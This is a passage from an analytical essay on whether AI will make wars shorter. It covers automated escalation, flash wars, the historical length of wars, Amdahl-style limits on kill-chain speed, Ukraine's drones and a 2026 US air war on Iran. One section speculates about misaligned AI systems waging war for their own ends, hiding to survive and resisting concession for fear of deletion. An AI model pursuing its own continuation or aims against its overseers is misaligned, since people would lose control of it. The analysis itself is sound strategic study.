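| **A attacks** | A loses 20, B loses 100 | A loses 60, B loses 60 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states. If A is certain that B will wait, A should wait too, because it would lose 20 even in a successful surprise attack. If A is certain that B will attack, A should also attack and lose 60 instead of 100. When A is unsure, let *p* be the probability that B attacks. A's average loss is 100*p* if it waits and 20(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 20 + 40*p*, if it attacks. Attacking gives the smaller average loss once *p* is above one third.

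Suppose that faster weapons make a surprise attack more effective, so that the attacker loses only 5. By the same calculation, A should attack once *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Both states still prefer peace to any war, but much less suspicion is now enough to start one.

Suspicion can also feed on itself. Say A thinks there is a 5% chance that B plans to attack. That is below 11%, so A would wait. But B faces the same table and might attack out of fear of A. If A thinks this adds another 10%, the total is 15%, and A attacks. B can reason the same way about A, and each has more to fear once it realises that the other is doing so. With the original numbers, 15% would not have been enough to start a war.

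Schelling's problem and Scharre's make each other worse. A suffers the same losses whether or not B's government ordered the attack, so a known chance that B's drones will start shooting by mistake adds to *p*. Less trust in either side's machines therefore strengthens the case for striking before they act.

A secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and hit back, makes attacking first less attractive. If retaliation raises A's loss to 80 from attacking first and to 90 from a simultaneous attack, A should attack only when *p* is above about 89%. Real governments also have options that the table leaves out, such as putting forces on alert, moving them out of danger, or asking the other side what is going on, all of which take time.

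### The fear of losing too quickly

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observed that researchers had paid comparatively little systematic attention to how autonomous weapons might affect peace between major powers. Two years later, the political scientist Michael Horowitz addressed that question in the article "When Speed Kills". In a talk with the same title, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how these weapons can speed up operations and reduce human control. NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of one of his seminars, reports his point that a side fighting at machine speed can win a conflict faster but also lose it faster.

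Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without being connected to any nuclear weapon, by making governments afraid of a sudden defeat. A government may fear that its non-nuclear forces could collapse before it had time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before anything lands, or pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to launch. Either policy would make a mistaken launch more likely.

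Horowitz is far from sure that this will happen. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders usually dislike limiting their own choices over escalation. Nuclear war plans already cover the possibility of a conventional defeat, and faster detection of a launch might even give leaders more time to think. He concludes that much depends on how confident a state is in its second strike. A state has little reason to accept dangerous automation if it expects its nuclear forces to survive, and more if it fears a disarming first strike, as the table also implies. His conclusion rests on theory, because, as he stresses, there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in their nuclear systems.

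### A cascade along a border

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe several ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone, without claiming that any is inevitable. One scenario is an extreme case of automated escalation. Robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from a quarrel. Millions of drones come to guard the borders between hostile states. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the drones' software, along with automatic counterattacks against anyone who crosses them.

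Each counterattack is too aggressive, crossing another of the opponent's red lines and setting off a larger response. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult, and backing down would make them look weak at home. The machines keep fighting even as the people they were defending die, and the conflict grows into a global war.

The course of such a cascade depends on the size of each response relative to the provocation and on the time between responses. Suppose a clash begins with ten drones. If each side answers with one and a half times the force it faced, the tenth response involves about 577 drones. If each side answers with four-fifths of the force it faced, the tenth response involves about one. At one response an hour, the ten responses take less than half a day. If governments deliberate for a week before each one, the ten take more than two months, and governments have ten chances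 to end the conflict. In this model, speed does not affect whether the conflict grows, but it determines how much it grows before people can react.

The early steps of the scenario are fairly plausible, because leaders like to automate threats, and a threat that fires by itself is more convincing. The later steps need more support. Most real rules of engagement have upper limits, and a border clash between two countries would have to draw in many others before it became global. A fleet that guards a border may also be unable to kill a whole population. Political choices also matter, since the leaders in the scenario could sometimes stop the fighting and choose not to. Relatedly, Critch and Tsimerman classify the scenario as intentional killing by states because the killing starts from an intent to kill, even if nobody meant to kill everyone.

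### Has any war started by accident?

The historical record is a problem for this case. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war is accidental, though leaders often do not intend its length or bloodiness. Deadly mistakes between hostile states have usually ended without a war. In 1988 the US Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. Although American and Iranian forces had fought that same day, the two governments did not go to full-scale war.

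Wars that leaders start on purpose, expecting the quick victory that Hammes warned about, are much more common than accidental ones. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI could encourage this mistake by seeming to offer a quick way to destroy an enemy's leadership. By that reasoning, generals' belief in very short wars may be a greater danger than faulty drones.

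History is only partly reassuring, though, because people made the decisions in all of these cases. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, Iran's government had time to consider what it wanted. A flash war would remove that time, so past human restraint is weak evidence of what machines would do. These cases do suggest that an accidental clash would become a long war only if governments chose to continue it. Leaders would face that choice after the first exchange, probably with casualties to avenge and poor information about who had started it.

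The flash-war argument also applies only where the pace of fighting depends on how fast each side decides, rather than how fast its weapons travel. This is true of cyberattacks, short-range drone fights, laser weapons and online propaganda. Missiles fired between continents take about half an hour to arrive. A government whose forces can survive the strike therefore gains almost nothing by responding in two seconds instead of 15 minutes, and it gains a good deal by using that time to check that the warning is real.

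This narrows the danger but does not remove it, because a fast fight can start a slower one. Horowitz points out that nuclear and conventional forces may share command systems, so a conventional conflict could put nuclear systems at risk. If two states' cyber weapons attacked each other's networks for a few minutes and happened to disable some of these shared links on both sides, each government would see part of its nuclear command system fail in the middle of a crisis. The start of a disarming first strike would look the same, and each government would have to decide whether to wait.

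## The case for fast battles inside long wars

The two sides in a flash war might run out of drones within a day, and their governments would then have to decide whether to keep fighting. Sceptics of short wars expect that governments would often continue. They accept that AI could make battles much faster, but they think wars end for reasons that have little to do with the speed of combat.

In *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued that a war is not a single instantaneous blow. If it were, each side would commit everything at the start. Neither can, because a country fights with its armed forces, its territory and people, and its allies, and these do not all come into play at once. Land and population matter once the fighting reaches them, and allies often join late. Both sides also expect further battles, so each holds something back, which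 gives the other a reason to do the same. Clausewitz thought even a lost war may not be final, since the loser may see defeat as temporary.

AI mainly affects the first of these resources. Software that coordinates thousands of drones could let a country use far more of its forces in the first hour, but it could not make an ally decide sooner or remove obstacles such as mountains.

### The short-war fallacy

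The historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman calls the recurring faith in quick victory the "short-war fallacy" in *The Age of Forever Wars* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). Europe's generals expected the war of 1914 to end by Christmas, and Japan's leaders hoped that a surprise attack in December 1941 would settle the conflict with the United States. Both wars lasted years, and endurance decided them more than skill in battle did.

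Freedman thinks planners keep making the mistake of planning for short wars because nobody can make a good case for knowingly starting a long one. A general who admits that a war might drag on seems to doubt the army. Even planners who know better worry that the enemy believes it can win quickly, so they concentrate on the opening days. Militaries therefore judge new technology, including AI, mostly by whether it promises rapid success on the battlefield.

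Short-war plans often fail because the attacker underestimates the enemy's political resources. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 assuming Britain would accept it, but Britain sent a fleet. Political results can also differ from military ones. Israel pushed back the Egyptian army after it attacked in 1973, but Egypt's president, Anwar al-Sadat, still got the direct talks he wanted. In *Iran and the Forever War Trap*, Freedman applied the same reasoning to the American campaign in Iran, judging that it might not become a long war but had already failed as a short one.

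### How long wars between states have lasted

The Correlates of War project, a database that American political scientists began in the 1960s, provides a better baseline for the length of wars than selected examples do. It lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, excluding conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. Going by its dates, about half of these wars ended within five months and roughly one in seven within a month. About three in ten lasted more than a year. The average is a little over a year because a few very long wars, such as the one in Vietnam, raise it.

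Short wars are therefore fairly common, and most wars are not long. But the shortest war in the database, between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969, lasted about four days, so a war between states that ended within hours would be shorter than any recorded there.

The list excludes some very short conflicts because it requires a minimum number of deaths, and it omits wars against territories that it does not count as states. It leaves out, for example, the 1896 war in which Britain bombarded the Sultan of Zanzibar's palace and won in about 40 minutes. The project also treats an invasion and the resistance that follows it as separate wars. By its dates, the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan lasted 11 weeks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq lasted six, though both were fast campaigns inside much longer conflicts.

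India's 1971 war with Pakistan is a fair counterexample to the sceptics. Freedman counts it among the quick victories, since Indian forces won in 13 days. It was also decisive, because East Pakistan became Bangladesh, which has stayed independent. It helped that India lay between the two halves of Pakistan, so the Pakistani army in the east could not get reinforcements. Most of the local population also wanted that army gone, and guerrillas had been fighting it since March. India also did not try to conquer the rest of Pakistan, whose government could accept the loss and survive.

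None of these conditions concerns how fast India made decisions. An attacker with faster machines might isolate a defending army more quickly, but to get the same result it would still need a limited aim or a defeated enemy with something left to protect.

### Bombers and precision strike

Enthusiasts for new technology have wrongly predicted short wars before. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that bombers would devastate cities so quickly that civilians would force their governments to make peace before the armies had mobilised. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, and Britain fought on. British and American bombing killed several hundred thousand Germans, but Germany's arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944, and its government surrendered only after Allied armies overran most of the country.

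Japan is a harder case for the sceptics. It surrendered nine days after an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, while it still had millions of soldiers under arms. By then it had also lost most of its navy, an American blockade was crippling its industry, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. Historians still disagree about how much the bomb and these other pressures each contributed to the surrender, but the bomb came at the end of a long war.

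*Ghost in the Machine*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that by 1955 some Americans had so much faith in the bomber that they wanted the Air Force to absorb the Army, on the grounds that nuclear weapons had made land warfare obsolete. By 1961 President Kennedy saw that the country needed a more flexible strategy, because nuclear weapons had neither deterred small wars nor offered a way to win them.

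After the 1991 Gulf War, many American strategists put similar hopes in precision strike, which combines sensors, computer networks and guided weapons to find and destroy targets from a distance. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) revisits the doubts that the strategist Colin Gray raised in 1996. Gray accepted that the new weapons would sometimes decide a war, but he expected the advantage to fade. Their success would lead enemies to copy the technology, attack the flow of information it relied on and change how they fought.

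Gray was largely right. American air power and Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Kabul within weeks in 2001, but they returned to power 20 years later. Wirtz suggests that rising costs, the spread of the technology, and enemies motivated by religion or ideology made precision strike less useful than its supporters had hoped.

James Lacey, who expects machines to win the decisive early battles, could reply that Gray's enemies had years to adapt, whereas a war of a few hours would leave no time. This is a good point about learning during a war, but militaries also adapt in peacetime, as the PLA has done with its plans for spare command posts.

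New weapons can also produce quick victories that do not end the war. In 1940 Germany combined tanks and aircraft to defeat France, a great power with a large modern army, in six weeks. Britain refused to make peace, and Germany lost the war five years later.

### What automation needs to work

Bombers and guided missiles are imperfect guides to AI because they did not make decisions. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a reason to expect trouble with AI in particular. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning mostly automates prediction, which means using existing information to fill in what is missing. Software can predict that rain is likely, but whether to carry an umbrella is a judgment that depends on how much you mind getting wet.

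Good data and clear judgment become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and Lindsay argues that both depend on stable institutions. A ride-hailing company, for example, has standard maps, records of a huge number of earlier trips and a settled idea of what counts as a good route. Laws and shared technical standards keep these conditions stable.

War undermines these conditions. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so there is little data to learn from, and the enemy tries to corrupt what there is. Governments, generals and allies also disagree about what they want and how far they will go to get it. Lindsay considers eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning. One is that what the machine learns should not change quickly. If AI makes war faster, what each system has learned goes out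 of date sooner.

He accepts that automation works for stable, clearly defined problems, which fits the record of naval guns that shoot down missiles. He expects the most useful military applications to be in supply, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis, the areas most like civilian work.

Lindsay also revisits a warning by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only when people use and fix it in the field. During the Vietnam War, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. The missile shield would have had to work the first time, in a war of 30 to 90 minutes, against weapons whose behaviour its designers could only guess at.

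The shorter a war is, the more its result depends on software that has never been tested against its opponent. This is a stronger reason not to count on a quick victory than to doubt that wars could be quick, since two untested systems could also destroy each other's forces within hours.

Parts of Lindsay's argument are out of date. He wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, treated AI as automated prediction and called general AI science fiction. One of the eight conditions is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning based on broad background knowledge, and language models have since become much better at such reasoning. They can also write and repair software, which weakens Parnas's point when the fault is easy to see. Better reasoning helps less when the enemy hides its weapons until the first day of war, or when a government has not decided what it is fighting for.

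Lindsay thinks that military automation could make conflicts longer. An enemy that cannot beat automated forces has good reason to avoid them. It may corrupt their data, open a new front where the machines have no relevant training, or attack civilians. It also cannot easily tell how much its opponent values what it is fighting for, because a state that sends robots instead of sending soldiers to die may simply be afraid of losing people. The enemy might try to find out by killing civilians or dragging out the war. Lindsay therefore expects AI that wins battles at little risk to soldiers to produce longer political conflicts and more civilian suffering.

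He sees signs of this in the American drone campaigns, but they are weak evidence. Groups such as the Taliban had good reason to fight a long war against a much stronger opponent whether or not it used drones. Freedman points out that insurgents often choose long wars because they would lose short ones.

### Suffering and the will to fight

Paul Scharre doubts that losing machines will make anyone give up. He told 80,000 Hours that, politically, people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end. He sees war as violent negotiation that starts when peaceful negotiation fails, and each side's willingness to bear losses is a large part of its bargaining power. That willingness is hard to measure beforehand, and Scharre, like many other analysts, wrongly expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within about 30 days.

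Machines could make such a contest longer. Suppose a government would give up a province rather than lose 50,000 soldiers or spend $300 billion. If it loses 500 soldiers a day, it reaches its limit in 100 days. If it instead loses 10,000 drones a day at $10,000 each, it spends $100 million a day and reaches its limit after 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Its factories or budget would probably fail first, but the losses themselves would put little pressure on it to stop.

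The example leaves out what happens when the drones run out. A government that can no longer protect its people might surrender before many of them have suffered, because it expects that they will. Scharre allows for this. He thinks countries generally give way when the difference in power is very large, though some fight on. His argument is therefore strongest when the two sides are fairly equal, or when the weaker side cares much more about the outcome.

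*Ghost in the Machine* goes further and predicts that wars between machines would be easier to start and harder to finish. It argues that killing people would remain the objective, because human suffering has the greatest effect on the political will behind the machines. If so, a war that began between robots could turn against cities once both sides saw that destroying robots was not weakening that will.

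Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI could help attackers break this kind of deadlock. He starts from Clausewitz's belief that defence is the stronger form of war. Part of the defender's advantage is psychological, because people value what they have more than what they might gain, and they take bigger risks to avoid losing it. In many experiments, people treat a loss as about twice as important as a gain of the same size. If an attacker would accept 10,000 casualties to take a province, a defender with this bias might accept 20,000 to keep it.

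A machine need not have this bias, and it does not get tired or frightened. Payne concludes that AI should favour the attacker, who also has the advantage of moving first. Scharre called the argument interesting on the podcast but would not endorse it.

The argument for short, decisive wars probably applies better to battles than to wars. Machines may fight no harder to defend a hill than to take one, but the governments that own them still decide whether to make peace and would still hate to lose territory. Defenders also keep their physical advantages, such as prepared positions and short supply lines. And if machines on both sides never tire, attackers lose one of the usual reasons to give up.

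Payne himself sees a danger that an AI system might keep pursuing its original aims after its own government would have settled for less. People often discover how much they want something only once the fighting has begun, and many wars stay limited because leaders lower their aims as losses mount.

### When the fighters are AI systems

Most of these sceptics are thinking of wars between human societies. If two misaligned AI systems fought each other for their own ends, the argument about suffering would largely not apply. Neither side would have grieving families, tired soldiers or elections to face. Killing civilians would reveal little about an AI system's resolve unless the system cared about them. The argument would still partly apply as long as an AI system needed people to run its power stations and repair its hardware, because those workers could refuse or change sides.

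Lindsay's point about judgment also weakens. A single AI system would not have to settle arguments among a cabinet, several military services and a dozen allies before acting, although copies that lost contact with one another might adopt conflicting plans. Payne's point about loss aversion may not matter, because if neither side has the bias, the defender gets no advantage from it.

The data problem would remain and might get worse. Each system would face an opponent unlike any that had fought before, and that opponent would have good reason to hide its abilities and supply false information. Parnas's warning about software that must work the first time applies to both systems.

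Part of Clausewitz's argument also still applies. An AI system might be willing to commit everything at once, but mines, factories and power stations would still be scattered across continents, and human governments might still join the war late. A system that expected to lose a quick fight would have the same reason as an insurgent group to avoid one. It might need only some computers and electricity to stay in hiding, while the Taliban needed recruits, money and conviction to last 20 years.

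It is less clear what would make such a war stop. People often surrender while they can still fight, as Japan did in 1945. A system that never tires would stop only if it could not continue or if it expected to do better by conceding. Such a war could be very short, because a system with no pride or voters might concede as soon as it calculated it would probably lose. It could also last until one side had nothing left to fight with. Pakistan could give up its eastern half and remain a country, but an AI system that expects the winner to delete it gains nothing by conceding, unless the winner can make an offer the system has reason to believe.

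## Which parts of a war AI speeds up

An AI system might concede a war as soon as it calculated that it would lose, but the fighting first has to put it in a losing position. Missiles and drones have to reach their targets, and both sides have to replace their losses. People who expect wars to last hours and people who expect them to last years disagree first about how much AI can speed up these steps.

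### A time budget

Suppose a missile strike on a moving target takes 120 minutes from the first sensor report to the explosion. Staff spend 90 of those minutes, the decision time, identifying the target, choosing a weapon and getting approval. The other 30 are delivery time, when a launcher moves into position and the missile flies. If software makes the decisions 100 times faster, the 90 minutes shrink to 0.9 and the whole strike takes 30.9 minutes, which is 3.9 times faster. Even instant decisions would leave the 30 minutes of delivery, so faster decisions alone could make the strike at most 4 times faster.

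The same reasoning works for any cycle. Let *p* be the share of the cycle that is decision time, and *s* the factor by which decisions get faster. Delivery keeps its old share, 1 − *p*, while decisions now take only *p*/*s*:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the example, *p* is 0.75 and *s* is 100. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to explain why adding processors can speed up a program only up to a limit.

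Most of the time saved comes from making decisions ten times faster, which cuts the strike to 39 minutes. Making them 100 times faster cuts it to 30.9 minutes, and going from 100 to 1,000 times saves another 49 seconds. A person who takes a full minute to approve the strike adds about 3% to the total. Lacey writes in Small Wars Journal that Israeli commanders in Gaza reportedly had 20 seconds to decide on targets found by an AI system called Lavender. Cutting a one-minute approval to 20 seconds would make this missile strike about 2% faster. For most long-range weapons, flight time is a larger limit than human approval, though the Cipher Brief article is right that a person limits the speed of a very fast decision cycle. Human decisions slow a response most where delivery takes seconds, as in a warship's defence.

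The cycles in this table are invented but roughly realistic. In each one, decisions become 100 times faster.

| Task | Decision time | Delivery time | New total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a computer network | 20 hours | 10 minutes | 22 minutes | 55 times |
| Hit a vehicle with a short-range drone | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 4.8 times |
| Hit a moving target with a missile | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 3.9 times |
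| Advance 200 km on the ground | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days | 1.2 times |
| Replace a destroyed missile launcher | 6 months | 18 months | 18 months | 1.3 times |

Scharre's estimates for whole conflicts, given to 80,000 Hours, follow the same order. He thinks fighting in cyberspace could unfold in minutes. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, and an exchange could last several hours, up to about ten. A ground invasion would take at least days and perhaps a couple of weeks. These figures assume heavy use of AI, and he expects aircraft engines to improve only slowly.

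Five rounds of the 120-minute strike would take ten hours, or a little over two and a half hours with the faster decisions. If Scharre is right that an exchange between AI-driven forces could still last ten hours, either launchers must need a lot of time to move and reload between rounds, or people must still be making some of the decisions.

The formula probably understates some of what AI can do. It describes one cycle, but a military runs thousands at once, and the number it can run depends on how many people it has. Scharre points out that 10,000 remotely piloted drones need about 10,000 pilots, whereas one person might launch a swarm of 100 autonomous ones. Choosing targets better could also reduce the number of strikes a side needs.

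Militaries can sometimes shorten delivery time too. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from trucks and could be miles away by the time US radar had located the launch. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by two academics, describes how the United States solved this problem a decade later by arming its Predator drones, so the aircraft that found a target could also fire at it. A weapon already circling overhead has done most of its travelling before the cycle begins, and AI could let a military keep many more such weapons in the air. This helps much less with tanks and supply trucks.

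### Cyber operations

Decisions take up nearly all the time in a cyberattack. Scharre notes that Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. He expects machines to take over cyberwarfare long before they run ground battles, because it already takes place in software and the pressure to react quickly is similar to that in financial trading.

A cyberattack that takes effect in seconds usually follows long preparation. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States have linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. They had spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks, learning how the equipment worked. Engineers restored power within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. The hackers spent most of their time in the networks on reading, planning and trial and error, and AI has become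 much better at all three.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests their hacking ability with a simulated attack on a company's network. The model has to work through a long chain of steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, which the institute estimates would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In 2026 the institute reported that a model had finished the whole chain for the first time, though not on every attempt. This is good evidence that AI can carry out an intrusion without help, but weaker evidence about an attack on a military, because the simulated network had no defenders trying to throw the intruder out, and real defenders would have AI too.

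The argument that cyber wars would still be fairly slow is that planning and responding to attacks takes longer than carrying them out. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers how AI might change 48 features of cyber conflict that other researchers had listed. Two of these are that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically and that it moves more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. An intruder's program can spread in seconds, but somebody has to decide which networks matter and what disabling them would achieve. They also have to choose between using their access now and saving it for later, since an attack often reveals how they got in. The victim's government also needs time to work out who attacked it.

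AI could shorten some of this by comparing thousands of possible targets and estimating what would fail if each went down, but it can't settle the disagreements within a government that Lindsay describes. Two misaligned AI systems would not have that delay, so a cyber war between them could run much closer to network speed at every level of decision-making.

Even a very fast cyberattack could have little effect on the wider war. Lohn notes that many analysts consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, and that such attacks have played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He doubts there is a single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. An attack on networks might matter most if it blinded the other side for the half hour that missiles were in the air, but the speed of the war would then depend on the missiles.

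### Drones and the front line in Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the war was in its fifth year by 2026. It is the largest test so far of cheap drones against a capable enemy. Both sides have greatly shortened the time between spotting a target and hitting it.

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how Russia uses the Lancet, a drone that can circle over an area before diving into its target. In January 2026, a reconnaissance drone sent the position of a German-made anti-aircraft gun near Kharkiv to a Lancet crew, who destroyed it. Open-source trackers had counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, while its targets are often worth millions. By spring 2025, Ukraine had made more than 1,000 combat flights with Bumblebee drones, which steer themselves in the last part of an attack.

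The front line has nonetheless moved very slowly. Russian forces took the town of Avdiivka in February 2024 and were still fighting for Pokrovsk, a little over 40 kilometres away, in November 2025, an average advance of less than 70 metres a day.

Drones have made it harder to advance in Ukraine. A "kill zone" extends behind each front line, where any vehicle or group of soldiers in the open is likely to draw an attack. By most accounts it reached a few kilometres from the front early in the war and 15 kilometres or more by 2025. Suppose a vehicle drives towards the enemy at 30 kilometres an hour, and an enemy drone team can strike every ten minutes. The vehicle crosses a three-kilometre kill zone in six minutes, before the first strike lands. Crossing 15 kilometres takes half an hour, which gives the team time for three strikes. If each strike misses half the time, the vehicle has a one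 in eight chance of getting through.

Now suppose AI lets the team strike every two minutes. The team gets 15 attempts, and the vehicle's chance of surviving falls to about one in 33,000. The attackers have fast drones too, but they must move in the open while the defenders can stay under cover. So when both sides make faster decisions, the side that has to move suffers more, and the war as a whole can slow down.

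Scharre says soldiers at the front similarly report that nobody can gather forces for an assault, because drones spot them and the defenders prepare. He also thinks the front is static for many reasons. Minefields, fortifications and a shortage of infantry would have slowed both armies even without drones.

At sea, drones had nearly the opposite effect. By Scharre's account, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small drone boats packed with explosives and effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet, sinking or damaging warships worth hundreds of millions. Warships are large, hard to hide and slow to replace. The drone boats nearly decided the war at sea, but the war on land continued.

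Ukraine has seen very little of the kind of AI warfare that some expect to bring quick victories. Its drones are mostly remotely controlled and do not work together in swarms. Robots would also make heavy losses easier to accept. An army would not send 100 crewed vehicles across a kill zone if it expected 12 to arrive, but it might well send 100 cheap machines. Ruzic reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, expects robots eventually to do all of the fighting and the kill zones to empty of people. The stalemate is therefore good evidence about what drones do to human attackers, but weaker evidence about what they would do to fully robotic ones. Still, the robots would have to cross the same ground, and the defenders could have swarms as well.

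### The air war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces used AI far more heavily than in any earlier war. Their main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Lacey credits with a large part of the gain in speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can pick a target, choose an aircraft or other weapon, order the strike and watch the result, all in one program. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems.

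US officers claimed very large savings in decision time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had turned work that took hours or days into seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force special operations said threat warnings now reached pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That would be at least 400 times faster, though the pilot still has to turn the aircraft away.

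Other accounts are more modest. An expert told CBS News that AI had cut operations from days to hours. A source who knew the system said that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what Maven had done. Some of the claims come from people with something to gain. The Debrief describes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had helped send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets. He made the statement to protect the military's use of xAI's systems from a lawsuit over pollution from the company's data centres.

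The pace of the strikes is better documented. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported strikes on 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Cooper described as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Later official totals appeared in Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Cites Air Superiority and 8,000 Strikes in Operations Against Iran* (2026) and the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*. The Pentagon's AI chief gave the final figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. The daily rates below are rounded because every total was reported as "more than" the figure given.

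| Days of the campaign | Total targets by the end | New targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–10 | 5,000 | 440 |
| 11–21 | 8,000 | 270 |
| 22–30 | 11,000 | 330 |
| 31–38 | 13,000 | 250 |

The first day was by far the busiest, but it depended least on fast decisions because planners can prepare an opening attack for months. After that, the pace fell to a few hundred targets a day, while the military used Maven much more. Breaking Defense reports that classified use rose by 89% from one month to the next, and that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the chunks of text a language model reads and writes.

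If choosing targets had been the main limit, more use of AI should have brought more strikes. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, has set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, according to *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast. At that rate, staff could approve 13,000 targets in 13 hours, or in about five and a half days if they rejected nine out of ten candidates.

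Aircraft are a more likely limit. *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back '40 Years'* gives totals of more than 10,200 flights and 13,500 strikes for American and Israeli forces combined, or about 270 flights a day with 1.3 strikes each. Hitting twice as many targets a day would have taken roughly twice as many flights, or more weapons on each aircraft. The attackers may also have run short of targets worth hitting, which faster software could not fix. By July, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list was "mostly exhausted".

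On the first day of its attack on Iran, the United States struck at roughly twice the pace of the first day of the 2003 attack on Iraq, another large opening assault on a state. This increase cannot all be credited to AI, since the weapons and the size of the force had changed too. Newsbeast relays a comparison with the coalition fighting Islamic State, which took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria, while the United States hit that many targets in Iran in four days. That is about 45 times faster, close to the fiftyfold gain that Lacey's figures imply for targeting. But this comparison is less fair, because the coalition used a limited force and was looking for scattered fighters, often in towns.

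### What the strikes settled

On the first day of the campaign, strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Cooper later told the Senate that his forces had achieved their military objectives "in less than 40 days", the War Department reported. He said they had eliminated about 90% of Iran's 8,000 naval mines and destroyed 90% of its defence industry, according to Army Times (2026).

US intelligence assessments found less damage. According to The New York Times in May, and a summary in Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*, Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and of its pre-war missile stockpile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts Iran's pre-war ballistic missiles at roughly 2,500, so if the 70% applied to them alone, about 1,750 remained. Medill notes that Cooper disputed these reports before the Senate. Part of the disagreement may be about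 what counts as destroyed. An earlier assessment, covered in Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability*, found about half the launchers intact but may have included some that were buried and out of reach.

The political outcome is easier to judge. Khamenei's son took over and the government survived. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, which soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. They were still exchanging strikes in late November, though less intensely than at the start, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The standoff continued in December, according to the Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 4 December, Iran's top security official repeated that the strait would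 stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The United States was blockading Iran's ports.

The war had therefore not been decisive by December 2026, because both sides were still contesting the strait. Closing a strait takes far less force than winning a battle in it, since a few surviving mines and drones can keep tankers away, and the last 10% of them are harder to find than the first. Cooper thought Iran's ability to carry out its threats had collapsed, but he acknowledged that the threats were still "very loud" to shipping companies and insurers.

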